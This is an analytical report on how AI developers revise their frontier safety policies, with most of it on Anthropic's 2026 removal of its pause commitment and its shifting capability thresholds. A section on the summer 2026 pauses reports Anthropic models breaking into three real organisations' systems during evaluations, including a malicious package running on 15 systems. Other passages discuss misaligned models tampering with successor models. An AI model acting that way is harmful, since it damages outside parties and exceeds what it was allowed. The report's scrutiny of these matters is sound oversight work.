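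In 2024, Naver, a South Korean internet company, aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. It dropped both rules in version 2.0, and explained in a press release that separate criteria for context, use and impact would replace a single one based on performance. This could well be learning, since a large gain in performance may matter little in one product and a great deal in another, but it doesn't explain why Naver also dropped the quarterly check.

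### Do most revisions weaken the policies?

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened, removed or relocated one. That is 75%, and the share stays between 67% and 78% whichever company one leaves out. (Zhu's table adds up to 307 changes, a discrepancy too small to affect the percentage.)

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it overstates how fast the policies are weakening. A company that wants to relax a policy mostly has to edit or delete existing commitments, but it can tighten one by adding new commitments, which the figure omits. If every addition counts as a strengthening, the share of weakenings falls to about 48%.

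That is probably too generous to the developers. An addition counts even if it says only that the company "may" do something, and Meta alone supplied 57 of the 173. Without Meta, weakenings make up about 55% of all changes, additions included. Naver's count of additions is also inflated, because only a summary of its 2024 framework is public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, describes five developers' updated frameworks as fuller but with "weak teeth", and found that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

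Zhu counts all 54 changes that tighten one part of a commitment and loosen another as weakenings, which also raises the share of weakenings. Excluding these changes lowers the share to 70%, and counting them as strengthenings lowers it to about 58%. Under all three rules, existing commitments were weakened more often than strengthened, though the policies as a whole may not have become weaker.

A weakening in this sense can still be learning. Anthropic's longer interval between evaluations counts as a weakening, and so does any correction of a rule that was stricter than the danger required. But if developers had only been correcting mistakes in both directions, they would have tightened about as many commitments as they loosened. The imbalance suggests either that the early versions were too strict on average or that developers also had reasons other than correcting errors. The count cannot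 distinguish between these explanations. It also gives a commitment to pause the same weight as the frequency of a meeting.

### Are weakenings harder to spot?

On the strict reading, developers failed to identify 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) and 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). A gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the changes were independent, but they aren't, because a single changelog covers dozens of them.

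On the lenient reading, the gap nearly disappears, at 33% (61 of 187) against 30% (16 of 54). Developers were about as likely to say nothing about a strengthening as about a weakening, but they were less clear about the weakenings they did mention. They only partly announced 37% of weakenings, compared with 22% of strengthenings. Microsoft's "adjusting" is typical of the vague wording.

Google DeepMind accounts for most of the difference. It fully identified none of its 23 weakenings and 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Across the other companies, the strict rates are 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings. Zhu points out that the asymmetry appears in seven of the eight revisions, but in four of those seven, the developer strengthened four commitments or fewer, and recoding one of them would reverse the result. There is therefore good evidence that Google DeepMind's accounts are lopsided,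 but only weak evidence that the industry's are.

### Who did the coding?

Zhu used a Claude model for the first round of coding on the 710 entries and was the only person to check its work. Zhu checked 244 entries individually and a sample of 45 from the rest, changing one entry in the sample. The model then coded all the entries three more times without seeing the earlier codes. Zhu re-examined the 249 entries where any of these runs disagreed with the existing code, had fresh copies of the model code them again, and reviewed the remaining disagreements.

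The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu moved changes from silent to partly announced, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Zhu deserves credit for publishing the earlier figures, since the corrections made the developers look better. Still, the lenient rate is hard to rely on heavily when rereading the same documents changed it so much.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was above 0.9 on whether a change was material and on its direction. It was about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change, below the 0.667 usually required even for tentative conclusions. Most of those disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced. The 75% figure is more reliable than the asymmetry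 between weakenings and strengthenings, because only the asymmetry depends on that distinction.

Anthropic makes Claude and also wrote the policies behind 165 of the 392 changes. The coding shows no obvious bias in its favour. Zhu and the models coded 88% of Anthropic's changes to existing commitments as weakenings, a higher share than for any other company except OpenAI, and the overall strict rate would be 66% without Anthropic. But models from one family may misclassify a sentence in the same way, so their agreement could reflect a shared error. A human coder or a model from another company would provide a better check, and Zhu has released the documents and instructions needed to do this.

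There is no known replication or reply from a developer. The closest thing to outside confirmation comes from Stelling and colleagues, who had already found several of the same changes by reading the xAI and Google DeepMind frameworks. This confirmation is only partial because Zhu used some of their examples to calibrate the coding.

### Concern for appearances, or oversight?

Zhu argues that decoupling explains the asymmetry better than structural secrecy does, because only decoupling predicts that companies will say less about changes that reflect badly on them. This follows only if deliberate changes weaken a policy as often as they strengthen it, which is doubtful. Somebody usually has to propose a new threshold and argue for it, so the people who write the changelog will know about it. But an editor shortening a paragraph can change a "will" to a "may", or drop an item from a list, without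 their knowing. Structural secrecy would then keep more weakenings than strengthenings out of the changelog, even if nobody cared about appearances.

The additions also fit poorly with Zhu's explanation. A company that wanted to look good would advertise its new commitments above all, but developers failed to fully identify 62% of them. xAI strengthened 23 commitments and added 22 without publishing an account of any of these changes. Zhu also compares only public texts, not what the companies did, so the study cannot show decoupling in its original sense.

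Drafts of the changelogs could help settle the matter. If an early draft listed a weakening and someone removed it or made it vaguer, concern for appearances would be the better explanation. If the weakening never appeared in any draft, an accidental omission would be more likely.

### When the text stays the same

Comparing versions also misses changes in how a developer reads its own rules. Watchtower, a site run by the non-profit Midas Project, tracks these changes as well as edits. In the project's account of the findings, Gallagher describes OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment for such a model. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not seem to meet that standard, but called the wording "ambiguous" and said the requirement was meant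 only for models that also had long-range autonomy. Outside critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler found the wording clear. If OpenAI's reading stands, the commitment covers fewer models than many readers thought, and Zhu's method would record no change.

Gallagher concludes that developers tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Watchtower is good at finding such cases but cannot show how common they are, because a developer that quietly keeps a difficult commitment gives it nothing to report. OpenAI's 11-day halt in September 2026, which no written rule clearly required, shows that a developer can also be stricter in practice than its written policy.

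Outsiders may have little information to judge by, as a case involving Google shows. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about them, Google answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that it had run further ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on an entirely new model. Google could settle the question by publishing the date and results of the further evaluations.

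## Was Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in 2026 learning or loosening?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite effective the same day. The company withdrew the general promise, behind every earlier version, not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic still describes the safeguards it thinks such models need, but now presents the most demanding ones as recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

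The removal is a third-order change on Hall's scale, because Anthropic changed the goal. It had tried to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It now prioritizes the total risk from all developers, and argues that this total could rise if a careful company stopped while others continued.

### What Anthropic dropped, kept and added

Anthropic also stopped using AI Safety Levels to set future requirements, though it still uses "ASL-3" as a name for protections it already has. It found lists of controls "overly rigid" for more capable models and now describes what a developer of such models should be able to argue, for example that even a well-resourced team would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably.

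The policy has one column for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and another for what it recommends to every developer. The two differ sharply at the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic recommends security that protects against theft by states, roughly Level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, an American research institute. Anthropic itself plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

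Anthropic kept the safeguards already in force, its Responsible Scaling Officer, and a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund stress that the company weakened only its commitments about future models.

The first of two kinds of document Anthropic added is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls the goals "not hard commitments" but promises to grade its progress openly. It also promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company cannot meet it, which comes close to a rule against loosening.

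The other addition is the Risk Report, due every three to six months. In it, Anthropic estimates the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains whether the benefits justify the risk. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to a danger its rivals create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and has been significantly redacted. In version 3.0, "highly capable" meant able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

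Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving highly capable models:

- It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

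Neither promise covers a close race in which one developer is careless, the situation Anthropic says it wants to prepare for. Uncertainty led Anthropic to apply stronger safeguards in 2025, when it could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. But it now has no duty to wait if it cannot tell how close or how careful its rivals are, and it expects to lack this information "in many cases".

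### Anthropic's argument, step by step

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, gave his own account in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He makes much the same argument as the company's announcement but is franker about the internal problems.

Anthropic had hoped that tests showing a model had crossed a threshold would give it evidence to put before governments and rivals. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, its models now pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic can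 add safeguards as a precaution, but because it is uncertain about the risk, it has a weak case for asking others to do the same.

Governments acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. The company says scaling policies helped shape transparency rules in California, New York and the European Union, but that safety has won little support in the US federal government. Karnofsky thinks no regulation has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause.

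Some safeguards are beyond what any company can build alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report on defending model weights against the most capable states, which describes the highest level of security as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no way to protect the weights from states in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the business so tightly that the effect would be similar.

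The old policy gave Anthropic a strong incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky thought this incentive was distorting the company's risk assessments. He argues that staff can report risk more honestly if a finding of high risk no longer leads automatically to a halt.

He also designed the Roadmap to contain more goals like the 2023 policy's goal of defending against jailbreaks, which was ambitious but achievable. The policy pushed many departments to cooperate on these defences, and he believes Anthropic would not have built such strong ones without it. The ASL-3 security standard had more mixed results, partly because staff disagreed about what it required.

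Anthropic concludes that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Karnofsky expects that a pause today would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but doubts anyone can specify them well enough in advance to make a promise.

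### What had Anthropic learned since 2023?

The best evidence of learning is that Anthropic discovered the ambiguity of its thresholds by testing real models, and explained what it had assumed and what showed the assumption was wrong. But this finding is a stronger reason to improve the thresholds than to drop the pause commitment, because a company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous could just as reasonably decide to wait.

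The disappointment with governments was partly new. Karnofsky points out that political interest in strict regulation was near its peak when Anthropic wrote the first policy, so optimism was understandable. But he also says that he lost that optimism well before 2026 and that losing it did not prompt the revision. One reader who replied to him questioned the premise that governments had disappointed, because the European Union's code of practice already tells developers to proceed only if they determine that systemic risks are acceptable. Developers determine this largely through their own frameworks, so the code is a weak substitute for a firm promise in the framework.

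Anthropic writes in its announcement that it had already recognised in 2023 that the later safeguards would "likely be difficult or impossible" to achieve unilaterally, and that it hoped governments would be helping by then. It later learned how soon it might need those safeguards. The RAND evidence is also less relevant than it looks, because it concerns Level 5, whereas Anthropic's recommendations call for security at roughly Level 4, both for novel weapons and for automated research. Karnofsky's doubts about stopping state attackers extend to Level 4, but neither he nor Anthropic estimates what that level would cost or how long it would take.

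Karnofsky reports that people inside Anthropic hesitated to declare a threshold crossed when the company would then have had to stop. Anyone could have predicted this in 2023, but the report that it happened is new evidence, and the company's own record partly supports it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. If the model had reached the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the most immediate risks from misaligned models.

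Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. Anthropic may have dropped a badly designed rule that was distorting its judgement, or it may have abandoned a limit as its models were about to reach it. In Anthropic's favour, it had already volunteered much of the analysis by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. But if the problem was that Anthropic could not judge itself fairly, it could have kept the consequence and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

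The premise about rivals had the least new evidence behind it. In version 3.0, Anthropic describes the danger of one developer pausing while others rush ahead, but says that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it changed its policy because of a forecast. The forecast may be right, but the danger was already known. METR discussed it when it introduced scaling policies in 2023, and recommended an escape clause to deal with it. Anthropic already had such a clause, and had widened it in 2024.

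Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment was mostly a loosening. The company had learned a good deal about its tests and about what motivates its staff, but the main thing it had learned about pausing was that it might soon have to do it, at great expense. The removal would count as learning if Anthropic had shown that a pause would increase the total risk, but it has asserted this without publishing much evidence.

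Karnofsky first pushed for the rewrite in February 2025, which counts against the theory that one particular model caused the change. But Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2 in the next three months with the pause commitment still in them, so for a year outsiders relied on a promise that one of the company's main advisers on the policy wanted to replace.

### The case against Anthropic

The dispute that followed was largely about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He asked how far the company had broken its promises and how much it had benefited from people who believed them. He also noted that Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when it made the commitments. So when Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core aim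 of scaling policies, he speaks with more authority about his own work with METR than about what Anthropic's staff were telling people at the time.

One reader who replied to Karnofsky recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had compared the policy to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. They had told the reader to hold the company to it. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky agreed that such claims were probably partly true, but he had seen few specifics about who promised what. He also wished that the first version had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

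Anthropic can answer that its competitor clause and the board's power to amend the policy were always public. A careful reader could have worked out that the promise was conditional. But most people don't read footnotes, and Anthropic's 2024 changelog had assured them that the commitment still stood. If the company gained recruits and goodwill because people took the commitment literally, it owed them more than a condition in a footnote.

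Critics also objected that Anthropic had cited the same competitive pressure that the promise was supposed to withstand. A company with no rivals loses little by pausing, so it hardly needs to promise to. The promise was valuable because it let people know what Anthropic would do when competitors were close and a pause would set it back. If close competition is a good enough reason to withdraw the promise, then it never offered protection in the situation people wanted it for.

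A related objection, raised by one reader, is that a cautious developer stops being the cautious one if it speeds up to match a reckless rival. Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes the world safer only if it behaves better than whoever would replace it. Its safety research and its stronger defences against jailbreaks are some evidence that it does. However, Anthropic weakens this justification for staying at the frontier each time it gives up a safeguard to keep pace with rivals.

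Others complained that Anthropic treated the political climate as outside its control, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of the people best placed to persuade governments that a pause is possible. Another commenter argued in the company's defense that it was already promoting independent auditing and legislation by publishing its risks and seeking outside reviewers.

Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and that he had been right to call it empty. A commenter asked where he had said so beforehand. "Empty" is too harsh, because the policy led Anthropic to build and pay for its ASL-3 safeguards, but it proved unreliable when it would have required a long pause.

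### Why two sceptics came to a kinder view

In their GovAI analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund were also negative at first. They worried that without the pause commitment, Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company with such a commitment attracts scrutiny if it breaks it and sends the world a credible warning if it pauses as promised. They doubted that a report in which the company admitted high risk but defended a release would have the same effect.

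They became more positive partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and because the competitor clause had made the commitment conditional anyway. Williams and Freund compare three courses open to the company:

- keep the commitment and actually pause, which would mean falling behind;
- keep it until a pause was due and then invoke the competitor clause, which would tempt Anthropic to understate how much risk its own models added;
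- drop it openly, explain why and add other measures.

They prefer the third, because they think being honest about constraints is better than retaining promises that nobody will carry out. They also value what Anthropic added. No other frontier developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, and the Risk Reports can cover internal models, which may be dangerous before any release. The Roadmap has concrete near-term goals, whereas Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, so this competitor clause could strengthen its safeguards.

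Their argument for honesty is a good reason to prefer version 3.0 to an insincere version 2.2, but it is not evidence of learning, because it assumes that Anthropic would not have kept its word. The objection to the second course also applies in part to version 3.0, which still lets Anthropic proceed by arguing that its models add little risk, though it needs approval from the board and the Trust to rely heavily on that argument. Had Anthropic waited, it would at least have had to point to an actual rival's shortcomings. Karnofsky concedes that waiting would not obviously have been wrong.

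Still, version 3.0 has some of the honesty of the Clean Air Act, which keeps the health standard separate from the question of cost. The policy still states what Anthropic thinks safety requires, and Anthropic promises that its Risk Reports will address any gap between that and what it does. But Anthropic has replaced most of the specific requirements with a "strong argument", so it will often be hard to say how large the gap is.

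Williams and Freund remain concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other companies may copy the weaker commitments but not the reports. They suggest that Anthropic could have made commitments that didn't depend on what rivals did, such as promising a minimum level of staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals, or requiring the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. They also think a company that blames a collective action problem should be pressing harder for regulation.

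### How Anthropic graded itself

On 2 April 2026, five weeks after publishing the Roadmap, Anthropic announced that it had met two of its goals. It had launched "moonshot" research projects on security and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects under way.

Anthropic did what it said it would, and it set harder goals after meeting an easy one. But a company can launch a project or write a report whenever it chooses, so these results show little about whether the Roadmap can make Anthropic do something difficult. A better test is Anthropic's goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks better than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for reporting flaws through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic could fail at that, and readers would then see whether it admitted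 the failure or rewrote the goal.

Risk Reports have a firmer timetable. Anthropic released the first one with version 3.0, so the next was due by 24 August. There is no known report of a missed deadline, which is weak evidence that Anthropic met it. In version 3.4, published on 8 July, Anthropic allowed each report to describe its models and activities as they stood up to 30 days before publication. It explained that it wanted to be thorough without having to add last-minute developments. This is a sensible lesson for a company that had finished its evaluations three days late in 2024, and readers lose little by it.

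Other edits affected who checks the reports. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised feedback from "separate internal reviewers" and gave unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.1 dropped the word "separate", and the changelog described the edit only as a change to how Anthropic uses feedback. Since version 3.4, Anthropic has guaranteed the unredacted text to at least 200 employees, while the rest get a minimally redacted version. It announced this change and explained that a growing company needs to limit who sees some sensitive information. But Anthropic also relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much, and fewer of them can now compare that version with the unredacted text.

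However, Anthropic also strengthened outside scrutiny. It gave the Trust the power to request reviews and, since version 3.4, has promised to disclose every redaction in the public report. These changes partly address Williams and Freund's complaint that the company would be assessing its own work.

### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research three times since the start of 2026. The table gives the main conditions in each version.

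| Version | When a model reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | Lower threshold: it can do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Upper threshold: it can dramatically accelerate the scaling of AI |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost; or AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automation, and could accelerate further |
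| 3.4, July 2026 | The same replacement test; or progress is also twice the fastest sustained pace seen before AI helped significantly, and further acceleration seems likely |

Anthropic called the April change a clarification. Some readers had taken "compress two years into one" to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which might not double the rate of progress because progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic said it meant doubling the rate of progress itself. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally improve models ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would improve them about 81-fold in a year, as much as two normal years would.

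The July change made the threshold harder to reach. Suppose AI used to improve by ten points a year on some scale, and now would improve by only five without AI's help but still improves by ten with it. Under version 3.1, this could count as a doubling because ten is twice five, but under version 3.4, progress would have to reach 20 points a year.

Anthropic's reason is that if AI's help only makes up for a slowdown, the trend might continue at the same speed. It wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate. The threshold also applies if Anthropic only expects the acceleration. But models could come to do most of the research without AI as a whole advancing any faster, and a misaligned model would then have many chances to tamper with its successors. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned models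 in such settings, but it only requires the company to report on the risk and includes no promise to delay.

This threshold also matters more than the others because it triggers compulsory outside review and both promises to delay. Each time Anthropic raises it, those duties are further from taking effect.

Meanwhile, Claude was doing more of the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, at less than 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact figures deserve some caution. They suggest that the old lower threshold, which Anthropic already found hard to rule out in February, would have been far harder to rule out by August. They don't show that progress has doubled, and the company is not known to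 have declared that threshold crossed.

That same month, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Whether this is consistent with Anthropic's threshold depends on how "dramatic" is interpreted. The threshold requires Anthropic to estimate how fast AI would be progressing without AI's help, and readers could judge better if the company published that estimate.

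The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons also changed. In version 3.0, a model reached it if it could "significantly help" groups such as a moderately resourced team with expert support to make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, in May, a model reaches it only if it could stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists through the whole process. That change loosens the policy, but the new text is also stricter in that the weapon need only be about as destructive as COVID-19.

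Two weeks later, in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. The quoted finding resembles the old wording more than the new, though Mythos 5 might have fallen short of the old threshold too, because it required greater destruction. Crossing it would have committed Anthropic to little beyond wider use of its existing protections, so the company had no strong incentive to avoid it. Assessing Mythos 5 against the February text would show whether the revision changed the result.

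### The pauses of summer 2026

In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This created no new duty, but Anthropic soon had reason to act on it.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security evaluations, the earliest in April. The Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

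Neither of the policy's two promises to delay required this. Like OpenAI's pauses that summer, the decision is evidence that a company may stop some of its work without a rule requiring it. But Anthropic stopped only part of its training, and only after its models had caused harm. The old commitment was meant to stop a dangerous model before it caused harm, until the safeguards were ready.

The policy was also poorly suited to this kind of incident. Williams and Freund had noticed in the spring that Anthropic had dropped cyber operations from version 3.0 without explaining why. Earlier versions had listed these only as a capability under assessment, so the old pause commitment would probably not have applied either. The omission still looks unfortunate, because the next serious problem involved a risk Anthropic had just removed from the text.

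Rivals' reactions that autumn gave some indication of how they respond when one company holds back. In his September essay, Amodei called for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

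Karnofsky's prediction that some companies would take advantage of a pause therefore remains plausible, but at least one major rival followed Anthropic's lead on a measure less demanding than a pause. Anthropic could have made a similar offer before it gave up its pause commitment, by promising to stop for a fixed period if named competitors did the same. Version 3.4 of the policy, the latest known, predates both the pauses and the promise about evaluators, so Anthropic could abandon either without revising the policy.

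## By what criteria could an outsider tell learning from loosening?

Almost every developer that rewrites its scaling policy says it has learned from experience. This statement doesn't help an outsider tell learning from loosening, because a developer that had simply found an old promise too burdensome would say the same. An observation helps only if it is more probable under one reading than under the other.

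### Weighing the evidence with numbers

An outsider can use Bayesian statistics to combine several observations. The outsider starts with the odds of learning, meaning the probability that the developer was learning divided by the probability that it was loosening. For each observation, the outsider then estimates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that observation under learning divided by its probability under loosening. A ratio above 1 favours learning, and a ratio below 1 favours loosening. Multiplying the starting odds by all the ratios gives the final odds.

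Suppose a developer raises a capability threshold, and an outsider who starts from even odds observes three things. All the numbers are invented.

| Observation | Probability if learning | Probability if loosening | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes test results that support the change | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| It adds a dated promise that it could visibly miss | 45% | 30% | 1.5 |
| It had a model ready that the old threshold would have delayed | 15% | 60% | 0.25 |

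The final odds of learning are 1 × 2 × 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.75. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives a probability of 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or about 43%. Two of the three observations favour learning, but loosening is still slightly more likely because the observation about the waiting model outweighs the other two combined. Simply counting the observations on each side would have favoured learning.

The result depends heavily on each estimate, including the starting odds. Testing a new model often exposes faults in an old rule, so an honest revision might well come just before a launch. If the outsider raises the 15% to 30% for this reason, the last ratio becomes 0.5, the odds rise to 1.5, and the probability of learning rises to 60%. Someone who began by thinking loosening was three times as likely as learning would get only 20% from the original ratios. Nobody knows the true figures for scaling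 policies, so the method can't settle an argument by itself, but two people can use it to find which estimate they disagree about.

Each ratio must also account for the observations already counted. Suppose a changelog omits three weakenings, and the outsider gives each omission a ratio of 0.5. Their product, 0.125, would cut the probability of learning from 50% to 11%. But if one editor lost all three while shortening a single section, the second and third omissions add almost no evidence, and the probability should be closer to 33%. Similarly, a model near a threshold, a launch the following week and a large contract that depends on the launch are mostly one fact about the company's schedule. Giving such a group a single ratio is safer.

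A large revision can contain both learning and loosening, so an outsider will get clearer answers by judging one change at a time, starting with the most important.

### Nine things to check

One criterion is whether the developer said in advance what would lead it to revise a rule. The idea comes from planned adaptation, in which a regulator agrees to a re-examination before it knows the result. For instance, a developer might promise to lengthen the interval between tests only if slower tests found abilities that rushed ones had missed, and it could not choose a reason afterwards. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, makes a related proposal that developers write safety cases at set points in a model's development, then adjust their policies according to the contents and confidence level of those cases. A developer can game this criterion by stating a condition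 so vague that anything satisfies it, such as "improved understanding". Pistillo quotes a British government recommendation for thresholds that would also work here: observers with the same information should agree on whether the condition has been met.

Hall's definition of learning also suggests asking what the developer knows now that it didn't know when it made the promise. Older versions of the policy can help to date that knowledge. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it believed its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". The table that followed included protection against theft by states for models that could dramatically accelerate AI. Nine months later, Anthropic wrote that the higher safeguards might prove "outright impossible to implement without collective action", and that it had recognised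 the difficulty from the start. The earlier sentence may have referred mainly to ASL-3. If it didn't, either Anthropic changed its mind between May 2025 and February 2026, and could say why, or it was more optimistic in public than in private.

Evidence can mislead because the developer chooses which studies to run and which results to publish. Some evidence, especially about weapons, has to stay secret, so missing evidence should count less against a developer that revises a biological threshold than against one that changes a testing schedule.

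An honest review should find some rules that were too lax, so an outsider should look for changes that burden the developer. Economists call an action a costly signal if someone insincere would be less willing to take it. Restricting profitable research is a costly signal in a way that adding a paragraph of principles is not. The burden has to be real when the change is made, because strict rules barely constrain a company whose models are far from triggering them. Stelling and colleagues found that on 24 of their 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five they treat as leading in capabilities. One explanation they offer is that such companies are under less pressure to carry out what they publish.

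The timing of a revision matters because a rule burdens a developer most when it is about to delay a model. Stelling and colleagues likewise think unexplained changes may matter more near high-stakes deployment decisions. Vaughan's work on Challenger suggests looking at the whole series of revisions too, since each small relaxation can seem reasonable just before a deadline. But outsiders know only when a model came out, and the company may have seen its test scores months earlier. A developer could avoid suspicion by revising the rule as soon as internal tests suggested trouble, long before outsiders had heard of the model.

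The theory of decoupling suggests checking whether someone who read only the developer's account of a revision would find the commitments it had loosened. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". Its account of the next revision entirely omitted 27 material changes, by Zhu's more lenient count. One was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The only capability on that list was cyber operations.

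Developers can also move a commitment to another document. Anthropic moved its commitment on security audits to its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers its legal duties, and did not mention the connection in its account of version 3.0. The framework has a changelog covering four versions, but Zhu found that the first three were no longer available on the site that hosts it, so readers can't check the changelog against them. Readers with little time might start with the clauses on who makes decisions, because on the strict count developers failed to identify 78% of changes to governance, compared with 53% of changes to what happens after a test result. Zhu did not test whether such differences could be due to chance. A complete account is good evidence of candour, but the changes it discloses may still loosen the policy.

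When a developer replaces one rule with another, Hall's distinction between instruments and goals suggests asking what the old rule was for and whether the new one serves the same purpose. Anthropic made this easier in 2026 by listing what it had hoped its policy would do: push its own staff to build safeguards, encourage other companies to adopt similar policies, build agreement about risks, and get governments' help with the hardest protections. It judged that the first two had largely worked and the last two had not.

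This self-assessment is unusually clear, but it describes the purpose of the pause commitment in a way that makes the commitment easier to replace. It lists making safeguards a condition of training and launching models as a way to motivate staff. The Frontier Safety Roadmap, with its public goals, may motivate them just as well. But the condition also protected everyone else if the staff failed, which a goal can't do. The outsider should name a harm that the old rule would have prevented and ask whether the substitute would prevent it too, because a broad description such as "improving safety" can mislead.

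Shove and Walker ask who governs, and on whose behalf. An outsider can apply that question to a policy change by checking whether it required the consent of anyone outside management, and whether they could have refused. Consultation is weaker evidence than approval, and approval is weak evidence if the people giving it rely on management for their information. Outside experts can help only if they are free to disagree in public. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve developers promised to let external evaluators report their findings without interference.

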